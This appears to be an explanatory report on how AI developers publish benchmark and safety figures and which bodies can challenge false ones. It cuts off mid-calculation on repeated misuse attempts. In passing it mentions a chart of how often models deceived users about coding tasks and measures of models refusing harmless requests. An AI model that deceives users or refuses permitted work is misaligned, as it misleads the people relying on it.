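# Rules on how AI developers may publicly state capability and safety figures

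## What AI developers publish about their models, and which rules can apply

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, such as the ones behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and usually sells access to them. With each new model, the developer publishes numbers such as the share of a set of programming tasks the model completes or how often it refuses dangerous requests. A "published figure" is any number about a model's capability or safety that its developer makes public.

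Claims based on test results increasingly influence regulation, investment and the use of AI models in critical systems, according to *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. No single body polices the figures developers publish. Several agencies, courts and private organisations can object to a false figure on different grounds, and which of them can do so depends largely on where the developer published it and for whom.

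### Benchmarks and test setups

Most capability figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika et al., October 2025) describes a benchmark built from freelance projects that clients had paid for. An AI system attempts each project, and its score is the share of projects on which judges find its work at least as good as the human professional's.

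Benchmarks began as research tools. A better score on ImageNet, a large test of image classification, was evidence of a better training method, and methods that did well there tended to do well elsewhere. Developers now use benchmarks mainly to rank the models themselves, and they treat a score as a measure of how useful a model is in real work. Stanford HAI argues that they often do this without enough evidence.

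A score always reflects both the model and the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget the testers used. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has an "effort" setting that controls how much computation goes into an answer. It also has safeguards, filters that redirect many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable Anthropic model, so a test of Fable 5.2 can partly measure that other model.

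An earlier version, Fable 5, ranked differently depending on how independent testers handled the questions its safeguards blocked. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, it ranked at or near the top where testers let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer those questions, and its standing dropped significantly where they counted each refusal as a failure. Careful testers therefore publish the setup with the score. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gives the newer model 65 points on its index, the highest of 74 models. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels the result "Max, Default Fallback", which means the model ran at highest effort with the stand-in models switched on.

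### One release, place by place

Fable 5.2 is a useful example because Anthropic was selling the model and preparing to sell shares to the public in the same few weeks. Figures about it or closely related models appeared in nearly every kind of document that an AI developer produces.

Anthropic first published a launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which presents one underlying model in two versions. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine. The post lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) a few lines after reporting that the model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. It also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor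 Index, about twice the score its table shows for the strongest rival.

Journalists read launch posts and write about them quickly. Less than an hour after the announcement, Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, on the technology site VentureBeat, that both models had set new highs on "a variety of third-party benchmarks". An hour is not long enough to rerun any of them. Readers may also take "third-party" to mean that an outside party ran the tests, but a developer can run a benchmark that someone else wrote.

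Buyers are more likely to see the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which has a chart comparing the model on 14 benchmarks with two other Anthropic models and the leading models of OpenAI and Google. The Remote Labor Index appears here too, with 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The chart also shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

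According to small print under the chart, Anthropic ran its models with safeguards on and at the highest effort available unless a cell is labeled otherwise. The Remote Labor Index cell is labeled "High effort". The cybersecurity scores for the new release are for Mythos 5.2, which ordinary customers cannot simply buy. Anthropic refers buyers to the system card for all other details of its method.

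Staff and executives then repeat the numbers in interviews and on social media, where they seldom have room for footnotes. When Anthropic released the previous version, Fable 5.1, its employee Felix Rieseberg wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that the model had more than doubled Fable 5's score on a test of scientific research. Vellum, a software vendor that published its own review of the results, gives the two scores as 24.7% and 52.6%, with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. The comment was accurate, but it is harder to classify legally than the chart because it was one person's remark in a forum, addressed to engineers who might or might not be customers.

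### The system card

A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, limits and risks. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019 as structured documentation with headings such as "Intended Use". *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) points out that the readers of model cards are often developers who need to know whether a model suits the system they are building.

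For the most capable models, the card has since become more like a technical report. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's long review of the newest card, covers its chapters on biological threats, cyberattacks, and the model's resistance to manipulation, honesty and behaviour in alignment tests. It also covers findings from two outside testers, the non-profit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

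Many of the figures in these chapters are unlike benchmark scores. In one exercise on biological risk, teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Afterwards, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Both the participants' opinions and the graders' estimate are published as figures, and both bear on whether the model is too dangerous to release.

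Cards are long and written to a launch date, so they also contain mistakes. Anthropic issued a list of corrections two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. One correction changed the reported effort level for the model's best result on a benchmark from "max" to "high" but left the score unchanged.

Checking a card requires such details, and developers differ widely in how many they supply. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the elicitation, meaning the testers' effort to get the model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues observe that cards often look like scientific papers but omit basic facts about method. For example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice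 biology benchmark into an open-ended one for its o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a score on the altered version means something different from a score on the original, and outsiders can know the test was changed only if the developer documents it.

Developers also publish research papers for other scientists, who expect enough detail to repeat the work. That detail lets readers check a figure by trying to reproduce it, which they can't do when a developer publishes only a percentage. Some details should stay private in any case, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a bioweapon. For these details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the model card.

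### Safety frameworks, risk reports and share filings

The risk chapters of a card are based on the developer's safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines thresholds of dangerous capability. A model at the CB-1 threshold could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

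A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the severe risks its models pose and how it manages them. Its readers are mostly regulators, researchers and outside reviewers, and reviewers sometimes criticize these reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how Anthropic's models were being used, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and its framing.

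Meanwhile, Anthropic was writing for investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, two weeks before the launch of Fable 5.2, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed eight days after it. According to a notice on the cover of the October filing, neither the SEC nor any other regulator has ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus, and telling anyone otherwise is a crime.

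Investors consider benchmarks as well as revenue when they value AI companies. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells financial data, rated the durability of Anthropic's advantage over its rivals at 9.0 and cited a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

Developers can describe danger to investors in a different tone than they use with everyone else, and sometimes the substance differs too. Anthropic devoted 90 pages of its SEC filing to risks, including an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger in those pages to sound normal.

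Anthropic decided that Fable 5.2 did not trigger a threshold called Autonomy Threat Model 2. Mowshowitz objected to that decision in a review of the model's card, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. On 10 November, the day after the launch, Anthropic wrote in an amended share filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements may be correct, since a card assesses one model and the filing concerned a trend, but someone who read only the card would get a different picture from someone who read only the filing.

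Statements about danger can work as advertising. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported this alongside critics' long-standing complaint that such talk is "doom marketing", which makes a product sound worth having by describing it as too powerful to be safe.

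### Who can object to a false figure

| Who can object | Whom they protect |
| --- | --- |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumers, and businesses when they are the buyers |
| State attorneys general | Buyers in their own state |
| Competitors, in court | Themselves, when a rival's false claim costs them sales or reputation |
| Advertising self-regulators, such as the US National Advertising Division | Consumers and rival advertisers, through a process that companies join voluntarily |
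| The SEC, and shareholders who sue | Investors in the company |
| Enforcers of state frontier-AI laws, such as California's SB 53 | The public, against catastrophic harm |
| EU AI Office | People in the European Union, and companies there that build on a model |
| Benchmark owners | The benchmark's credibility, and everyone who compares scores on it |

Benchmark owners cannot fine anyone, but they can decline to vouch for a score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, would not run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its secret questions. That dispute was about secrecy rather than a false number, but it shows that owners can use their control over verification as leverage.

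If the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index were wrong, though nothing suggests it is, the rules that could apply would depend on where it appeared. On the product page, buyers see it below a price, so the first four rows of the table could all apply. In a share prospectus, it would concern the SEC and shareholders. In an employee's forum comment, it might count as advertising or as one engineer talking to others. In a research paper, it would probably count as science, which American law is much slower to regulate.

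Hardly anyone buys a subscription because of the figure of 13 out of 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise, so consumer protection bodies would struggle to show who had lost money because of it. But the figure bears on biological weapons, so state frontier-AI laws could apply.

Much of what a system card contains neither concerns catastrophic risk nor appears in advertising. If a developer misstated, only in the card, how often its model invents facts or flatters users, perhaps nobody in the table would have a clear basis to act, except possibly the EU AI Office. But Anthropic's product page refers buyers to the card for safety results as well as methods, and a lawyer could argue that this makes the card part of the sales pitch.

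## What a capability score claims and when it misleads

Developers seldom invent benchmark scores. In most disputes, the model did get the published score, and critics object to what the developer said about it or left out. A developer can fix a false score by replacing it, but an accurate score that misleads needs context, and reasonable people disagree about how much.

### Claims, criteria and constructs

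In the Stanford HAI guide, Olawale Salaudeen, Anka Reuel, Angelina Wang and Sanmi Koyejo suggest asking of any claim about an AI model what exactly the developer is claiming, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. They call this match validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a test score. On this definition, a benchmark is never valid or invalid by itself, because the same score can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for an ambitious one.

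A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct is an abstract quality, such as "intelligence" or "reasoning", that testers can only infer from what they measure. If a model gets its sums right, that is strong evidence that people can use it as a calculator but weak evidence that it is intelligent.

Their main example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to look up. Experts in the relevant field got about 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got about 34% with free use of the web, and guessing among the four options gives 25%. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 96.0% for the new model on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. That score alone is enough to support the claim that Astra picks the right answer to nearly all of these very hard science questions.

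Calling a GPQA score "graduate-level reasoning" is a much bigger claim than reporting the score. Anthropic used nearly those words in 2024 to label the GPQA row in its table of Claude 3 results. But a graduate student also has to choose a question worth asking, notice when the data look wrong, and answer without the four options that GPQA provides. A model may also reach the right option by recall or elimination. To support the larger claim, a developer would have to show that the score stays about as high when testers reword the questions or remove the options, and that models with higher scores do better at research. Salaudeen and colleagues sort such evidence into five kinds of validity: whether the questions span the claimed field, whether the score predicts a measurable outcome, whether it reflects the abstract quality being claimed, whether it carries over to other settings, and what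 happens when people act on it.

The problem with a capability score often starts with the benchmark itself. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a systematic review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition, and slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. A developer who prints "reasoning" next to a score may be repeating a word that the benchmark's creators never defined.

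### Two test setups, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with members of the public who tried the games first.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this score to two features of the foundation's standard test setup. After every move, the setup discarded the model's private reasoning, the notes a model writes for itself before it acts, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The setup also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move,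 and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard approach and an adapted setup it calls the Provider Adapter, which uses the same two features. It published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table gives Astra's scores at different effort levels.

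| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the adapted setup with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points above its best result in the standard setup. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

Both columns are defensible. A software company that buys access to Astra can switch on the same features, so 99.9% is a fair measure of what it can get from the model on games like these. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models from different companies through one plain interface.

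The problem was the comparison with other models. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and both of those scores come from the standard setup. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings but did not state that the other models ran without them, even though it had published evidence five weeks earlier that the same settings roughly triple Sol's score.

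The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread through the press. The technology site TNW repeated it twice, then corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (a harness is the software around a model). On equal terms, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. The gap between companies is less certain, because TNW reports that Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the standard setup, cleared every level in one built by Nvidia.

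ARC Prize promised to label both conditions clearly on its leaderboard. But the summary table on its *Results* page lists 99.95% for GPT-6, 100.00% for GPT-6.2 (released in November), and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in a single column, without showing which setup produced each score. So even the benchmark's owner makes it easy to compare scores from different setups.

A score can also be used to claim a broader capability than the test measures. According to TNW, OpenAI declared the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

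### Chance, and the best of many attempts

Suppose a model completes 80% of the 500 tasks in a benchmark. The 500 tasks are a sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks that the benchmark's creators might have chosen, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a share p of n tasks it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

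or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, about 3.5 points, so the score is compatible with a true level anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. Many announcements celebrate a lead smaller than that.

Repeating a test on the same tasks reduces only some of the luck in a score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, averaged over 25 trials. Averaging reduces the luck that varies from run to run, but every trial used the same 500 tasks, so the luck in the choice of tasks remains. Two models that attempt the same tasks share some of that luck, so a comparison between them can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest.

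Choosing the best of several attempts adds a bias. Imagine that a developer builds several variants of a model, all exactly as good as one another, tests each of them once and publishes the top score. On average the best of five lands about 1.2 standard errors above the true level, the best of ten 1.5, and the best of 27 about 2.0. On the 500-task benchmark, two standard errors are 3.6 points, so a developer whose variants all have a true level of 80% would typically publish something close to 83.6%. Every test in the story is honest. (The calculation assumes that each variant's luck is independent. If all 27 attempt the same tasks, they share part of it and the gain is smaller.)

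On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question, and the operators use the votes to rank models. In "The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4. The rules let a developer publish the result it preferred and withdraw the rest. To show how much scores can vary by chance, the researchers submitted the same model under two names and got scores 17 points apart. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

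LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it had published its policy on pre-release testing a year earlier, that it invited every developer to submit more models, and that a developer who tests more is not treating the others unfairly. It also rejected the idea that the variants are equally good, arguing that if they differ, picking the winner means finding a better model.

That reply is right, and a lucky winner would drift back down as new votes came in after release, but it does not help when the developer releases a different variant from the one it tested. The Llama 4 model that reached second place was an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, and the version that anyone could download later came 32nd. The second-place score was accurate for the experimental version but false as a claim about the downloadable one. Meta had used the word "experimental" in its announcement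 and denied inflating its results. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, a remark that Branford and Kraft quote.

OpenAI openly makes a milder selection, writing under the Astra tables that scores "are the maximum at any effort". Forlini reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (*Fortune*, 2026) that a draft the company sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The launch-day figure was higher and matches the result at high effort. Customers cannot know in advance which effort level will do best on a new problem, so reporting the highest score slightly overstates the performance they can expect.

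A developer that leaves out a whole benchmark is harder to catch. GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work across dozens of occupations, and EconoTimes (2026), a business news site, reports that the company published no GDPval result for Astra. OpenAI may have withheld a poor result, or it may not have run the test. TNW adds that Astra did worse than its predecessor on an economically weighted set of tasks in tests by Artificial Analysis. This makes the omission more notable but doesn't prove that OpenAI withheld a result.

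### Leaked answers, faulty tasks and undisclosed ties

A score also loses meaning when questions or answers from the benchmark were in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it happens easily because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) expresses a model's score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's real quality, ξ is a systematic bias such as memorised answers, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark. B is the sum of how well each task separates the best models. A task contributes most when its difficulty is close to the limit of what those models can do. Its contribution is multiplied by 1 − z, where z runs from 0 for a task that nobody has seen to 1 for one that is fully exposed. So B falls when models outgrow the easy tasks and also when tasks leak. If B halves, the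 random part of every score doubles.

GPQA Diamond is an example of a benchmark that models have outgrown. In OpenAI's table, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions out of 198.

SWE-bench Verified had both contaminated and faulty tasks. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, and the model passes if its fix satisfies the project's tests. OpenAI helped build this version in 2024 by paying engineers to weed out bad tasks, but in February 2026 it announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had audited the 138 tasks that one of its models failed most consistently, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required details missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name.

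That makes about 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every bug correctly but could not guess the hidden details might therefore score only about 84%. The best models were already just above 80%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked, including its own, could reproduce some original fixes or task details word for word. These problems compound each other, since a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that no honest solution would pass.

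Developers can check for contamination by writing new tasks. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that these old vulnerabilities might have been in the models' training data, and built a second version from vulnerabilities from the previous three months. On that version Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. The recent vulnerabilities may also be harder for other reasons, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI published both results, the 100% in its opening paragraph and the 39.0% in a table near the end.

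A developer's funding of a benchmark can raise similar doubts. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from experts. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Branford and Kraft recount that the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership quiet until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

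Branford and Kraft's view that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation seems too strong, because nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch AI had kept some of them back to check. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power in its own test, and the set of problems had also changed. These differences in test setup would have caused much less suspicion if readers had known from the start who paid for the benchmark and who could see the answers.

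### Numbers and charts that were simply wrong

Some capability and safety figures mislead because of simple reporting errors. When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, one chart showed a bar for 52.8% that was taller than the bar for 69.1%, which was the same height as the bar for 30.8%. Another chart, comparing how often models deceived users about coding tasks, gave GPT-5 a rate of 50.0% but a shorter bar than the older o3's 47.4%. The correct figure for GPT-5 was 16.5%. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI corrected the charts. The 50.0% figure made GPT-5 look worse than it was, so haste is a more likely explanation than deceit.

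The most quoted number from the GPT-5 launch was accurate but deserved more scrutiny. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, narrowly ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had just reported for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI disclosed that it had used only 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones that ran on its systems. Counting the missing 23 as failures would lower the score to about 71.5%. That is probably too harsh, but the lead was less than half a point, so the missing tasks could easily decide which model was ahead.

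OpenAI published its Astra launch post on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies and found five changed metrics. Astra's rate of hallucination, meaning invented facts, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. These changes moved Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact version and setup, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate.

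Outsiders can't judge whether 2% and 4.2% differ by more than chance without knowing the number of test items. Reuel, who co-wrote the Stanford guide, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that Astra's system card leaves out that number.

Another metric that changed in OpenAI's post was Claude Fable 5.1's score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest part. It went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and is now 87.8% again. These percentages fit a test of 41 problems, on which they would be 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. With so few problems, the 95% margin around 87.8% is about 10 points, so the whole swing is within the range of chance. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 was about 10 points in one version of the post and almost 20 in another.

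Some edits favoured Anthropic, raising its scores on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model version, setup and grading keep changing in the last days before a launch. He would like developers to state what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. This would take little effort and would let readers tell a corrected mistake from a second attempt at a better number.

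### The distance from real work

Buyers mostly want to know whether a model can do their work, which a high benchmark score may not show. The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects, so it comes closer to real work than most benchmarks. It has 240 projects, so Anthropic's 41.3% for Fable 5.2 means judges accepted 99. The margin of error is about 6 points either way. Chance cannot explain Fable 5.2's lead of about 20 points over Opus 5.5, but the half-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a single project. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI system scored 2.5%, or six projects.

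That record supports a strong claim about progress, but not the claim that Fable 5.2 could do 41% of freelance work, because the benchmark excludes projects that need conversation with the client or teamwork. The model's failures also matter to a buyer, because someone has to check every result to find the four in ten that are good enough, and the score doesn't include the cost of checking.

### What speaks for the published scores

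The same models tend to score well on different benchmarks. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the four leading models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. All four are also among the top six entries on ARC-AGI-2, an older puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize, with scores from 93.3% to 95.8%. Cheaper models score far lower, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61.3%. The order within the leading group changes from test to test, so a developer can usually safely claim that its model is among the best, but whether it is the single best usually depends on the benchmark.

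Developers also disclose a good deal. OpenAI's fine print included the setup for Astra's 99.9%, the 477 tasks and the "maximum at any effort" rule, and critics could recalculate these scores only because the company had published those details. Whether fine print is enough is a scientific question and also a legal one, under the law on deceptive advertising.

Some developers publish unfavorable results. OpenAI's table for Astra includes the Artificial Analysis index, on which Astra scored 61.2, compared with 65.7 for Fable 5.1 and 60.9 for Astra's predecessor. It also includes Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, on which Astra scored 57.2% and three Claude models each scored above 63%.

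Outsiders understate capability at least as often as developers overstate it. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models between 2022 and early 2026. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one then available, and the gap was growing by about four points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. Roughly half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. A claim that "AI fails at diagnosis", based on a small older model with its reasoning switched off, has the same defect as a launch post that compares scores from two different setups. Developers have a commercial reason to get the best out of their models. This biases their scores upwards, but it also means they rarely leave reasoning switched off by accident.

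## What a safety statistic claims and when it misleads

Most safety figures count failures, so developers want them to be low, preferably zero, whereas most capability scores count successes. A low failure rate is harder to establish than a high capability score because a test can miss rare failures and people disagree about what counts as a failure. Even a very small rate can add up to many failures when millions of people use a model or when one person tries the same thing a hundred times.

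A rate has a numerator (the failures) and a denominator (the chances to fail), and its publisher usually gives a comparison group. Here are the usual choices of each for four types of safety figure.

| Type of figure | Numerator | Denominator | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error or hallucination rate | Answers that graders judge false or unsupported | Questions in the test | Another model or an older version |
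| Misuse success rate | Attempts that get harmful help out of the model | Attempts in the test | The same model without safeguards, or an older one |
| Accident rate | Crashes above a chosen severity | Miles driven | Human drivers |
| Statement that a model is below a danger threshold | Dangerous tasks the model completes | Tasks in the test | A line the developer drew, often based on human experts |

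### Legal research without hallucinations

In 2023 and 2024, vendors of legal research software told lawyers that their AI tools invented little or nothing. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content, and one of its executives put the remaining rate at "nearly zero". Their tools search a legal database, and a language model then writes an answer from the documents the search finds.

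Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance so they could not pick convenient ones after seeing the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. All three did better than GPT-4 without a database.

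The vendors and the researchers counted different things as hallucinations. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. The link led to a genuine document, so the citation was, narrowly, hallucination-free. LexisNexis later said that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would meet that standard even if it answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

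A hallucination rate also depends on which responses the denominator includes. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates per question, but Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer, or answered without citing anything, on more than 60% of the questions. If we exclude such responses from both tools, about one in five answers from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with more than two in five from Ask Practical Law AI. The second pair of rates is more relevant to a lawyer who has received a complete answer.

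Some of the questions targeted known weaknesses, including 22 that rested on a mistaken idea of the law. The rates therefore don't measure how often the tools go wrong on a lawyer's everyday questions. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to test its Westlaw tool and agreed only after the researchers had published their first results. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), both companies disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said that its internal tests showed a lower rate.

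The Stanford study is out of date because it describes products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since released new assistants, Protégé and CoCounsel. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialised tools. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products equalled or exceeded lawyers in accuracy. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing. The test therefore can't show whether the products in the Stanford study improved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) adds that tests of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so trends are hard to establish.

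Courts keep finding errors that fall outside the vendors' narrow definition of "hallucination". In April 2026 a federal appeals court, in *U.S. v. Farris*, criticised a lawyer whose staff had prepared a brief with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations, which would not count as hallucinations if the term covers only invented cases.

Raw incident counts have no denominator. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI in that time, so the count can't show whether the tools got worse or lawyers used them more. The paper also reports that citation errors did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, which is better evidence because it is a rate.

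A figure can also lose its definition when others repeat it. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes the Stanford result as "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses", although that study, by Magesh and colleagues, also counted wrong statements and real cases that did not support the claim. The definition of a hallucination was also central to the Texas attorney general's challenge to a company's published error rate for medical software.

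### One attempt and a hundred attempts

To measure misuse, testers send a model requests for harmful help and count the unsafe answers. They usually also send harmless requests that look harmful and count the refusals. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a study of Google's models, uses both measures. Readers need both because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first. Another AI model often does the grading, and according to the same study, many of the problems its automatic graders flagged in real users' conversations were probably false alarms.

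Some published claims can't be checked this way. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that its safeguards "curtail a majority of the risk". A majority could be anything above half, and readers can't work out what share of attempts still succeeded unless they know how xAI measured the risk.

Suppose that a developer does publish a clear number, and that 1% of attempts to get dangerous instructions succeed. An attacker who tries once fails 99% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is

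0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

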